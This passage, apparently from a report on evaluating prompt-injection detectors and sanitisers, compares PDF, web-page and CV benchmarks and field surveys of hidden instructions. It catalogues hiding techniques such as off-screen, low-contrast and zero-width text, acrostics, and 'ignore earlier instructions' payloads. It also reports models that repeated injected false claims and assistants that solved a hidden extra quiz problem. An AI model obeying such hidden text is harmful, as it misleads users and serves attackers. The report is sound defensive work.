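F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

For the hybrid, this is 1,942 / 2,022, or 0.960.

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Extracted text, markers included | 1.000 |
| Hybrid | Structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost | Structure | 0.651 |
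| Rule baseline | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |

An F1 score is easy to misread. Flagging every file in this test set would catch all 973 injections and raise 1,946 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.500. Logistic regression on the structural features scored almost the same.

PromptGuard's F1 score was lower still, but its errors were mostly missed injections rather than false alarms. Its recall was 0.252, so it caught about 245 of the 973 injections. The F1 score implies about 40 false alarms, or 2% of the harmless files. Despite its lower F1, PromptGuard would suit an application that can tolerate few false alarms better than flagging everything would.

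The comparison also favored the hybrid because it had been trained on more than 23,000 files from the same generator, while PromptGuard was a general-purpose classifier. The gap between 0.390 and 0.960 therefore reflects both the hybrid's access to the PDF's structure and its training on similar files.

The structure's contribution is hard to determine. The structural models reached at most 0.651 without the text, so the cleaned text must account for much of the hybrid's score. If a text-only model trained on the same cleaned text also scored about 0.96, the structure would have added little on this benchmark, but that comparison is missing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian may well be right that a PDF should be examined before extraction, but these scores are not enough to establish it.

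### The perfect score and the markers

The text-only model made no errors on the test files. It used TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one file and rare in the others. Thienpreecha and Subramanian found parts of the markers and other phrases from their generator among the words with the most weight. A real attacker has no reason to include these phrases, so the researchers kept the model only as an example of a shortcut.

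The markers are in the PDFs themselves, so anyone who trains a detector on the files needs to remove them first. The same audit found no marker words in the hybrid's features. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had also barred the hybrid from using file paths, document identifiers and the labels for how they had hidden each payload.

Removing the markers leaves other differences in wording. The visible text comes from a limited bank of business and teaching snippets, while the payloads contain instructions to an AI system. A detector could learn that the vocabulary of these instructions always means an attack, and would then flag security manuals, as a wording classifier does.

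In another check, they shuffled the labels and retrained the models. A model cannot learn anything useful from shuffled labels, so a good score would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as test information leaking into training. One of their measures was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen injected file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The hybrid's ROC-AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

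This check cannot rule out shortcuts, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the markers as thoroughly as their link to genuine evidence of hiding. The TF-IDF model should therefore also have scored at chance level after shuffling, even though its original score was worthless.

### Where the false alarms fell

Thienpreecha and Subramanian ran a second test on only the 973 injected files and their 973 matched harmless files. The hybrid classified 95.9% of these 1,946 files correctly, which means it made 79 or 80 errors. Both tests used the same injected files, so the hybrid must have missed the same two, and the other 77 or 78 errors were false alarms on the matched files.

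The main test produced 78 false alarms in total. Nearly all of them, and possibly every one, therefore fell on matched files:

| Harmless test files | Number | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to an injected file | 973 | 77 or 78 (derived) | About 8% |
| Others | 973 | 0 or 1 (derived) | About 0.1% or less |
| All | 1,946 | 78 (reported) | 4% |

The derived figures assume that the hybrid used the same threshold in both tests. They also depend on the paper's current wording. An apparently earlier abstract by Thienpreecha and Subramanian gives 95.9% as the share of pairs in which the injected file scored higher, while the current version gives 100% for that share and 95.9% for classification accuracy. The accuracy figure matches the main test, where two misses and 78 false alarms leave 1,866 correct answers out of 1,946, or 95.9%.

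The overall false-alarm rate of 4% thus averages two very different groups and depends on how many files of each kind the benchmark contains. The same detector would have had a rate below 1% if there had been nine unrelated harmless files for every matched one, and a rate near zero if all the harmless files had been unrelated.

The perfect ranking of the 973 pairs is of limited use to a sanitiser, which receives one document at a time and has no matched harmless file to compare it with. Suppose the sanitiser flags any score above 0.5, and an injected invoice scores 0.9 while its harmless match scores 0.6. The ranking is correct, but the sanitiser flags both files. The ranking does show that something about the injected version raised its score, and a higher threshold might remove some false alarms without missing many more attacks.

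### Families withheld from training

In the main test, the hybrid had been trained on the attack families but not on the base documents. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also tested it on attack families withheld from training. It did well on several, but on acrostics it ranked the injected file above its matched harmless file in only 42.4% of pairs, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

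An acrostic spells out a message with the first letters of successive words or lines. The extracted text contains the message only in pieces, so a detector that has learned the vocabulary of instructions has little to recognise. The hybrid's result of 42.4% may not be worse than chance, since it is consistent with guessing if there were fewer than about 170 pairs. Either way, its scores did not help find acrostics. This result does not show whether a model would decode an acrostic and obey it. If it would not, missing one does little harm.

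For microglyphs, another family that uses steganography, the hybrid ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score when Thienpreecha and Subramanian compared the family with all the harmless test files. The hybrid may have missed many of the injected files, but the family's size could also explain the low score. If a family had 40 files and the hybrid caught them all, 78 false alarms would still bring F1 down to 0.51.

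The tests on withheld families are a better guide to unseen techniques than the headline score. The headline score measures how well the hybrid recognises familiar tricks in new invoices and memos, but an attacker can use a trick that was not in the training data. Results vary widely across the withheld families, so a single average would not predict the result for the next new technique. Even these tests are probably easier than a real attack that uses a new technique, because the withheld files share their document templates with the training files.

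### BrowseSafe-Bench

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes BrowseSafe-Bench, a comparable benchmark for web pages. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. The benchmark has 14,719 generated pages, 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing. The researchers took text from real websites, removed identifying details and wrapped it in HTML in one of eight styles. They then inserted an attack into some of the pages.

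Some payloads are in places that a browser does not display, such as comments, hidden form fields and hidden text. For others, a language model rewrote a visible paragraph, list item, footer or table cell so that the instruction fitted the subject of the page. The 11 attack types range from a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions to a request phrased as a hypothetical question.

Comments, hidden form fields and undisplayed text are also common on harmless pages, where they hold developers' notes, security tokens and labels for screen readers. If only the injected pages had contained them, a detector could have learned to flag every page with a comment. Zhang and colleagues therefore added harmless examples, which they call distractors, to both the injected and the harmless pages.

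They tested more than 20 model configurations and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of injected pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed. Averaged across configurations, it fell from 90.5% on pages with no distractors to 81.3% on pages with three, then stayed between 79.6% and 83.1% as the number rose to 12. The size of the initial drop is uncertain because only 44 test pages had no distractors, compared with more than 300 at each other level.

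Detection also varied with where the injection was placed. The next table combines two groups of rewritten paragraphs that Zhang and colleagues say can be treated as one.

| Placement | Visible on the page? | Injected test pages | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data attribute | No | 276 | 91.6% |
| Hidden form field | No | 104 | 91.6% |
| HTML comment | No | 127 | 90.9% |
| Undisplayed text | No | 169 | 87.4% |
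| Image descriptions and similar attributes | No | 105 | 86.8% |
| List item | Yes | 9 | 81.3% |
| Paragraph | Yes | 1,028 | About 75% |
| Table cell | Yes | 2 | 71.1% |
| Footer | Yes | 15 | 69.1% |

The models found hidden payloads more easily than visible ones. The gap in attacks caught is probably larger than the gap in the table's scores. If Zhang and colleagues used the same harmless pages for every row, the half of the score that measures false alarms is the same in each row, so a 16-point difference between data attributes and paragraphs means a difference of about 32 points in the share of attacks caught. The figures for list items, table cells and footers come from too few pages to rank them.

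Wording, as well as placement, may have made the visible payloads harder to find. Zhang and colleagues had a language model blend visible payloads into the surrounding text but inserted hidden ones directly. Across all placements, average balanced accuracy was 84.6% for payloads with explicit commands and 75.3% for those in camouflaged language.

An overall BrowseSafe-Bench score would be misleading for someone testing a hidden-text filter, because about 57% of the injections in the table are in visible text, which such a filter is not meant to catch. Most of the remaining 43% are in comments or attributes. The extractor on Saxton's bin-collection page returned neither, so with that extractor the filter would not receive those injections. Only the 169 pages with undisplayed text would test the filter directly.

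Zhang and colleagues also trained their own detector, with an F1 score of about 0.90. They then withheld different parts of the data to see what it could handle without practice:

| Withheld from training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.905 |
| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements | 0.788 |

The detector had no difficulty with new websites but did clearly worse when payloads were placed in new ways. Splitting the pages at random, or even by website, would therefore overstate how well it copes with new placements. CrackedPDFs' headline score has the same problem, although splitting by base document is still necessary to prevent memorisation.

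### Web pages that differ only in the injection

BrowseSafe-Bench put similar distractors in its injected and harmless pages, but it did not match each injected page with a harmless copy, so the two groups could still differ in topic, layout or source. In October 2026, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with 38,675 matched pairs. The injection came from a live website in 32,187 pairs and from BrowseSafe-Bench in the rest. A language model rewrote the surrounding page to remove private details, and Chen and colleagues then made one version with the injection and one without. Both versions keep the button labels, help text and other legitimate instructions that might confuse a detector.

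They tested detectors on 9,175 pairs. The table below gives results for the HTML versions. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Attacks caught (derived) | False alarms on matched pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
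| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |

The first five are general-purpose models instructed to detect injections. Four caught nearly every attack but flagged at least one in seven harmless pages. Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks.

Both studies tested Haiku 4.5. Its scores on BrowseSafe-Bench imply a false-alarm rate of about 27%, compared with 67% on the matched pages. The newer pages differ in other ways too, so the matching may not explain the whole increase. But a buyer who had seen only the earlier figure would have expected less than half as many false alarms as the matched pages produced.

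The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues built the benchmark, they used Sonnet 5 to check the pages and kept a pair only if it judged the harmless version to be harmless. In the detection test, Sonnet 5 was given different instructions and flagged a quarter of the harmless pages.

How refusals are counted also changes the score. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages. On HTML, its false-alarm rate was 6.5% among the pages it classified, but 23.6% if each refusal counted as a flag. Refusals are much like dropouts, so a report should also list them separately.

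Chen and colleagues trained their own model, BrowseSafe-Guard, which had the best balance of catches and false alarms. Its text version is small, with 0.8 billion parameters. In training, they penalised it both for wrong classifications and for failing to score an injected page well above its harmless partner. This discourages it from relying on topic or layout, which are the same in both pages.

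The detector was still tested on pages built the same way as its training data. In each pair, the injected page has an added passage and the harmless page has nothing in its place, so the detector could learn signs of insertion as well as signs of an attack. Its F1 score fell from 98.3 on HTML to 93.3 on Markdown versions of the same pages, which preserve the injection but drop most of the markup. The lost markup may have been evidence of hiding or a trace of how Chen and colleagues added the passage. A stricter control would add a harmless passage at the same place with the same markup.

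## Tests that follow hidden text through to the model's answer

A detector's score measures only whether it flags files, but people who rely on a model need to know whether hidden text changed its answer. Hidden text can change the answer only if the extractor returns it, the application passes it to the model, and the model acts on it. Coverage figures often combine these three events, but each needs its own test.

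| Event | How a tester scores it | What can prevent it besides a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: the text appears in the extractor's output | Search the output for a canary | The extractor ignores that part of the file |
| Delivery: the text reaches the model | Search the model's input | The application reads page images, or selects other passages |
| Effect: the answer changes | Compare the answer with one from the same document without the hidden text | The model ignores the text or refuses |

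Suppose a tester hides a payload in each of 100 documents. The extractor returns 80 of the payloads, the sanitiser removes 40 of those, and the model obeys four of the 40 it receives. Attacks succeed in 4% of the documents, but the sanitiser stopped only 40 of the 96 that failed. The extractor missed 20 and the model ignored 36. Without the sanitiser, the same model would have obeyed about eight payloads, so the sanitiser halved the number of successful attacks. If the application switched to a model that obeyed 95% of the payloads it received, 38 attacks would succeed with the same sanitiser.

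Testing delivery directly requires access to the model's input. Liu and Ming had this access for two desktop applications, LM Studio and Ollama. They searched the input for hidden or altered text and ignored the answers. Ollama delivered the text for 16 of their 25 PDF gaps, and LM Studio for 17. Commercial services don't usually show what the model received, so a tester has to infer delivery from the answer. A changed answer is good evidence of delivery if a control rules out other causes. If the answer doesn't change, the tester can't tell where the text was removed, or whether it was removed at all.

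With AI agents, delivery can also fail because the agent finishes its task before opening the document that contains the payload. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested payloads placed in the results of an agent's first to fifth tool calls (uses of a program such as a file search). The reported odds correspond to success in 12 of 20 scenarios at the first call, four at the second and none at the fourth or fifth. The paper attributes the decline to task length. With each extra step, three or four more scenarios ended before the agent reached the payload, so the zeros are not evidence that the model resisted it.

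Some tests record separately whether an attack reaches the model and whether it has an effect. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of an agent system. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs and partly succeeded in 2.0%. In another 21.6%, the attacker's content reached the model but had too little effect to count as a partial success. A second scoring method put full success at 5.3% and partial success at 7.3%, so the result depended more on how partial success was defined than on how full success was.

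### Seven services in March 2026

Liu and Ming used two tasks to test how their 25 PDF gaps affected the answers of seven commercial services. In one, the model summarised a short news article to which the extracted text added a false claim. In the other, it answered a question whose answer on the page differed from the one in the extracted text. Eleven gaps suited both tasks, two suited only the summary and 12 suited only the question, giving 36 combinations of gap and task. They ran each combination ten times on each service, for a total of 2,520 calls.

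For the summaries, Liu and Ming searched for keywords from the false claim and then read every apparent success. They did not count answers that only warned about hidden text. For the questions, they counted only exact matches with the false answer.

They also ran a control that removed the gap from each document but kept the visible text and the prompt. None of the 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of accidental matches below about 0.24%. Guessing and loose scoring are therefore unlikely to explain the successes.

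The criterion for exposure, at least one success in ten calls on either task, catches unreliable attacks, which can still harm some users. An attack that works on one call in ten has a 65% chance of meeting it. The stricter cut-off of eight successes identifies attacks that work nearly every time. An attack that works on half of all calls would almost certainly meet the first criterion but have only a 5% chance of meeting the second. The choice of criterion made little difference here, because most attacks worked either nearly always or never.

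Liu and Ming ran the same documents by hand through the vendors' web chat products. The table gives the number of gaps exposed, out of 25.

| Service | Through the official programming interface (API) | Through web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long in the API, Qwen 3.5 in web chat) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
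| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

The services exposed 113 of 175 pairs (65%) when tested through their APIs. Liu and Ming found a similar rate, 62% to 63%, when they tested PDF software without a model, which suggests that the models repeated most of what their extractors returned. The comparison is loose because the services may use different extractors.

The 11 hidden-text gaps are worth looking at separately when choosing a hidden-text filter. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 exposed all 11, Gemini 3 exposed ten and Kimi K2.6 exposed seven. GLM-5.1 had a low total because it mostly avoided the font-decoding gaps, not because it handled hidden text well.

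The payloads were false claims, not commands. When a model summarises an article, a false claim is hard to distinguish from the other factual sentences in it, whereas a command to send data elsewhere would also have to overcome any training against prompt injection. Liu and Ming did not study whether such commands would work, so their figures do not show how many techniques would let an attacker take control of a model.

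Newer models have since replaced the seven in the test, but Liu and Ming's comparison of versions suggests that an update may change little. GPT-5.5 exposed 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4, because it no longer returned text that was off the page, close to zero in size, or zero in height. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exposed the same 15 gaps. The most likely reason is that all three received text from the same extraction service.

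### Results for one ingestion path

An ingestion path is the way a product turns a file into the model's input. Gemini's web chat appeared to have two. It exposed none of the gaps when given one-page PDFs, so Liu and Ming added harmless pages and kept the attack on the last page.

| Pages in the PDF | Overrides | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 40 or 80 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
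| 120 | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

With the shorter files, the model behaved as if it read images of the pages, which do not contain the hidden text. At 120 pages, it behaved as if it read extracted text. Liu and Ming suspect the reason is cost, since processing images gets more expensive with every page. The switch happened between 80 and 120 pages, and Google could change that threshold at any time.

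Testing this product with only one-page files would have produced a perfect score, which would have been wrong for a long contract or report and for a developer using the same model through the API. The hosting company can also matter. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure, while Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 through both Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock.

Li found similar differences with Office files in October 2026. He gave five misleading documents to four chat assistants and four coding agents, with ten trials for each pairing. Attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, meaning the product repeated the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. Products from the same vendor differed widely. Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80% of its trials and Claude Code in 24%, while Google's Gemini was wrong in 100% and its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%.

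To find out whether extraction or the model caused the errors, Li gave three newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, only extracted text and a neutral question. He used four of the five documents and ran ten trials per model on each. All 120 answers were false with the misleading text, and all 120 were correct with text from a clean version of each document. Opus 5.5 checked an inflated invoice total against the line items, but those were also inflated in the extracted text, so the sum matched. For payloads of this kind, changing the model without changing the text made no difference.

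With an agent, however, the model helps choose how the file is read. Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets the user pick the model. Kimi K3 answered from the extracted text and was wrong in every trial. Grok 4.6 also had a vision model look at the rendered page and was right in every trial. Coding agents sometimes opened the file's internal parts in one run and relied on ordinary extraction in the next. Someone testing an agent therefore needs to repeat each test and record which tools the agent used, along with the product, entry point, date, and file length and format.

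### Sanitising web pages before retrieval

The services in these tests did not let users turn off the filters, so the tests could not measure how much the filters contributed. The benchmark *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* makes it possible to measure this for systems that retrieve web content. Its 6,200 pages imitate social media posts and carry payloads in five places. The test system retrieved passages and passed them to one of four open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. An attack succeeded if the model followed such an instruction in its answer anyway.

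| Where the payload was | No defence | HTML sanitising | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
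| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitising the HTML cut attack success by 60% to 67% for the first three rows and had almost no effect on the others. Normalisation, which combined NFKC with a rule that strips control characters, cut attack success by 66% for zero-width characters. NFKC leaves zero-width characters in place, so the stripping rule presumably accounts for most of that reduction.

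Screen-reader labels had the lowest success rate of the five techniques after sanitising, but their rate was nearly as low without the sanitiser. A tester who lacked the unfiltered results could conclude that the sanitiser handled these labels best. The extractor may have dropped many of the labels, or the models may have ignored them. The results do not distinguish between these explanations because the benchmark reports how often the injections succeeded, but not how often the hidden text reached the model.

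The last column includes a third defence, which makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. Part of the fall to 4.7% may therefore come from this requirement rather than from filtering. Nearly half of the attacks that still worked used visible instructions, which a hidden-text filter is not meant to stop.

The lowest rates are also hard to tell apart from scoring errors. An automatic detector decided whether each answer had followed an instruction. In a check against human labels, it wrongly flagged 43 of 840 answers that had not, or 5.1%. At that error rate, a perfect defence would still appear to let through about 5% of attacks. When people scored a sample of the results themselves, the average moved by no more than 0.8 points, so the detector was probably more accurate on the benchmark's own answers. (The counts in the check add up to 1,400, although the paper gives a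 total of 1,200.)

The filters did little damage to harmless content. On clean pages, HTML sanitising and normalisation together lowered mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top the first relevant result appears, from 0.462 to 0.450, and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second. The clean pages included harmless commands as difficult cases, but the paper does not report results for them separately.

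The researchers also tried reworded payloads on 2,350 real web pages. The attack success rate rose from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences and from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitising. The sanitiser removed nearly half of the successes for both the original and the reworded payloads, as expected of a filter that doesn't depend on wording. An adaptive attacker could also change the hiding technique, which this test did not cover.

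### Sanitising CVs before screening

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) switches defences on and off in a system that screens job applicants. His test set has 104 synthetic CVs, 72 with an injection and 32 without. The injections use nine techniques, one of which is plain visible text. Half of the injections use well-known phrases, and the other half paraphrase them to get around a wording filter.

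The defence has four stages. The first three remove markup that a browser would not display, clean up invisible and look-alike characters, and redact phrases that sound like instructions to the screener. The fourth, a fence, places the CV between markers in the prompt and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. An attack succeeds if the screener obeys it, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same CV without the payload, or if the verdict improves to the most favourable class.

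| Defences switched on | Successful attacks | Number out of 72 (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72 |
| Redaction of instruction phrases | 61.1% | 44 |
| Removal of undisplayed markup | 33.3% | 24 |
| All three filters | 16.7% | 12 |
| Fence only | 0% | 0 |
| All three filters and the fence | 0% | 0 |

The filter results closely reflect the make-up of the test set. The set has eight files for each of nine techniques, and six of those techniques rely on markup that the first filter removes. That leaves 24 of the 72 files. Twelve of them use well-known phrases, which the wording filter can redact once the characters are clean, and the other 12 are paraphrases. A test set with more markup tricks would have made the same filters look better.

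The zero for the fence is an assumption, because Barach used a simple program as the screener instead of a language model. The program always follows instructions it recognises outside the fence and never follows any inside it. Barach says a real model would sometimes follow instructions inside the fence, so some attacks would get through. The ablation therefore measures how often an instruction reaches the unprotected part of the prompt, not how often a real model would follow it.

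Flagging also worked better than removal. The detector flagged 68 of the 72 injected CVs, and the four it missed were paraphrases in plain view. Since 12 attacks got past the filters, at least eight were in CVs that the detector had flagged. These were probably paraphrases disguised with zero-width or look-alike characters. The disguise triggers the detector, but the sanitiser turns the text back into ordinary letters and then misses the paraphrase. An application that ignored the flag would pass a readable payload to the model.

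The detector flagged none of the 32 clean CVs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 11%. But Barach's synthetic CVs are shorter and more uniform than real ones, so they are an easy test for false alarms. His automated tests also check that an injected CV, once sanitised, gets the same score as its clean original.

### Crediting the filter or the model

Tests of real models on CVs gave much less uniform results. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, added injections to candidates' profiles and asked models to rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the rating rose. They used no sanitiser and gave every model the same kinds of attack. GPT-5 Mini raised its rating in about 21% of cases when set to reason at length, but in about 95% when set to reason as little as possible.

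A vendor who tested a useless filter with the first setting could report that 79% of attacks failed. The scoring rule can also lower the attack success rate, because a candidate already rated a strong match cannot rise any further. One model gave 34% of candidates that rating before any attack, so attacks on it could succeed in at most about two-thirds of cases.

A technique that a sanitiser misses will not always cause harm. In Saxton's test with the bin-collection page, three hidden instructions reached the model and it followed none of them. But a model that ignores one payload may act on another hidden in the same way. When Mu and colleagues hid job-related keywords in the profile, GPT-4o Mini raised its rating in only 6.6% of cases. It did so in 97.5% of cases when the hidden text claimed that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

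In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with five visible problems and asked for worked answers. The PDF's hidden text contained a sixth algebra problem, along with instructions for the assistants to identify themselves and perform a cryptographic signing task. Neither assistant visibly followed the instructions, but both solved the extra problem. Neither added a sixth answer when given a control quiz without the hidden text. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the results don't measure how often this happens. But a tester who had hidden only the instructions could have wrongly concluded that the text had no effect.

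Both assistants also mentioned that the sixth problem was not on the printed page. Under Li's scoring rule, that warning would make the attack a failure. However, the answers still differed from the control, because the assistants did work that was not part of the visible quiz. Scoring by Li's rule or by comparison with the control is defensible, but a tester has to choose one before looking at the answers.

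Relying on the model to resist injections can also make it reject more harmless documents. Mu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who tried to cheat, and the share of unmanipulated candidates it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. Retraining a model to recognise foreign instructions lowered the share to 35.9% when used alone, and combining the two defences lowered it to 26.8%. The filters in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* made about 2% of questions unanswerable, but the two tasks are too different to rank the defences directly.

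Measuring a filter's own contribution takes runs with the filter on and off, as in an extraction test, but here the model and prompt must also stay the same. The payload must also work reliably with the filter off, because otherwise the filter has few successful injections to prevent. Prompts collected from live websites test the whole system realistically but may not work reliably. A harmless false claim is often better for testing the filter alone. In Li's controlled test, all three models repeated every false claim they received, so a correct answer with the filter on would have been good evidence that the filter had stopped the text.

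## What hidden instructions look like in the field

Lists of hiding techniques don't show how often attackers use each one, which a tester needs to know to weight a coverage figure by actual use. Several studies published in 2026 searched web pages and CVs for real injections. Most of those they found were crude, and many were in places that a hidden-text filter never examines.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

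Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions. Security tutorials contain the same phrases, so they reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

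Searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, found another 3,312 injections, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages. Because these searches targeted injections, only the Common Crawl figures show how common injections are.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. The most common, with 3,504 cases, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Some of this repetition comes from very few websites. Five of the ten most common templates, with 4,274 cases (28% of the total), appeared on at most six hosts.

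Website owners had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Many of these owners were trying to disrupt AI crawlers, detect them or forbid them from reusing content. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets, such as a model's system prompt. The typical injection in this collection is therefore closer to a protest against scraping than to an attack on an AI assistant's user.

### Where the web instructions were

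| Place | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Structured data, comments and metadata | 2,892 | 19% |
| Page elements, not visible | 2,703 | 18% |
| Page elements, visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Page elements, text since removed or page unreachable | 1,669 | 11% |

HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. An extractor that reads only the page never returns them, so half of these injections are irrelevant to most document sanitisers. Whether the injections in the second row matter depends on the extractor, as with the comment on Saxton's bin-collection page. Only those in the third row are clearly ones a hidden-text filter should catch.

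Khodayari and colleagues counted everything in the first two rows as non-visible. For page elements, they opened each page in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds, found the text and checked whether the browser had suppressed or obscured it. The table below lists the hiding techniques they looked for, with each technique's share of all technique counts in the last column.

| Technique | Injections | Hosts | Share of counts |
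|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 | 54 | 27.5% |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 | 37 | 21.3% |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 | 131 | 20.7% |
| Font size of one pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 | 15.6% |
| Element no more than one pixel wide or high | 851 | 27 | 9.8% |
| Undisplayed element | 281 | 18 | 3.2% |
| Clipped or masked | 108 | 9 | 1.2% |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 | 3 | 0.3% |
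| Transparent | 20 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Moved far off the screen | 20 | 5 | 0.2% |

The average injection used about three techniques, so the counts add up to 8,726 for 2,703 injections. The most common combination was tiny, low-contrast text underneath another element.

Two of these definitions are broad. Text counted as low in contrast if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, but most people can easily read grey text that falls just short of that. The third row may also include text that a reader would reach by scrolling down. If so, some of the 2,703 injections were not hidden, and 236 is too low a count of the visible ones. Khodayari and colleagues found 69% of the visible injections at the top left of the page, as one would expect if text further down tended to count as hidden.

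### Weighting coverage by the web counts

Suppose a sanitiser has perfect filters for the four most common techniques in the table and nothing else. It catches four techniques out of ten, so its plain coverage is 40%. Its weighted coverage, using the last column as the weights, is 27.5 + 21.3 + 20.7 + 15.6, or about 85%. A second sanitiser that catches only the other six techniques has plain coverage of 60% but weighted coverage of about 15%, so the two measures rank the sanitisers in opposite orders.

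Even the weighted figure understates how many injections the first sanitiser would catch, because an injection that uses three techniques is counted three times, but one filter is enough to catch it. The first sanitiser's low-contrast filter alone would catch 2,397 of the 2,703 non-visible injections. The second sanitiser would catch between 851 and 1,309 of them (31% to 48%), depending on how often the six techniques it filters appear in the same injection.

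The result for the low-contrast filter varies greatly with what the tester counts:

| What is counted | Low-contrast filter | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Technique counts | 2,397 of 8,726 | 27% |
| Non-visible injections in page elements | 2,397 of 2,703 | 89% |
| Hosts with such injections | 54 of 139 | 39% |
| All confirmed injections | 2,397 of 15,387 | 16% |

The 89% is the share of hidden text in this collection that the filter would remove. The host figure is better for judging how many different website owners the filter would affect, since one owner may repeat the same line on hundreds of pages. Counted by host, the most common technique is placing text outside the window, which appeared on 131 of the 139 hosts. Both figures are for a filter that flags everything below the 4.5 limit, including a lot of ordinary grey text. A filter that flags only nearly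 identical colours would catch fewer injections.

The weights also go out of date. In the three months to January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in page elements disappeared, or about a third. But when Khodayari and colleagues looked up Internet Archive copies of the pages from a year earlier, 66% of the copies already contained an injection.

### How much of it is visible

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, gives a very different picture. It analyses injections that the security company's systems detected on web pages.

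| Delivery method | Share |
|---|---|
| Visible text | 37.8% |
| HTML attributes | 19.8% |
| Undisplayed or invisible elements | 16.9% |
| Zero size | 6.5% |
| Text matching the background | 4.9% |
| Off-screen position | 3.5% |
| Others | 10.6% |

Hidden-text filters don't address the first row, which covers visible text. Visible text makes up 38% of Unit 42's cases but 1.5% of those in the larger web study. Part of the difference arises because the web study includes text in headers and other places that browsers never show. Excluding those cases and the text that had disappeared raises the study's visible share to 236 of 2,939, or 8%. The web study's broad definition of hidden text may explain some of the rest. Unit 42 classed a message in the footer of a fake betting site as visible, but a test that checks whether text fits in the window might have counted it as hidden. The two teams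 also used different sources, and Unit 42 does not give the number of cases behind its percentages.

The ranking of hiding techniques also differs between Unit 42's data and the web study. Unit 42 names four ways of visually concealing text, which together make up 31.8% of cases. Of these cases, 53% use undisplayed or invisible elements and 15% use matching colours. In the web study, undisplayed elements account for 10% of the non-visible page text and low contrast for 89%. A vendor that filters only undisplayed elements could therefore claim to stop half of visually hidden injections or a tenth of them, depending on which source it uses. Anyone who reports weighted coverage for web pages should calculate it with both sets of weights.

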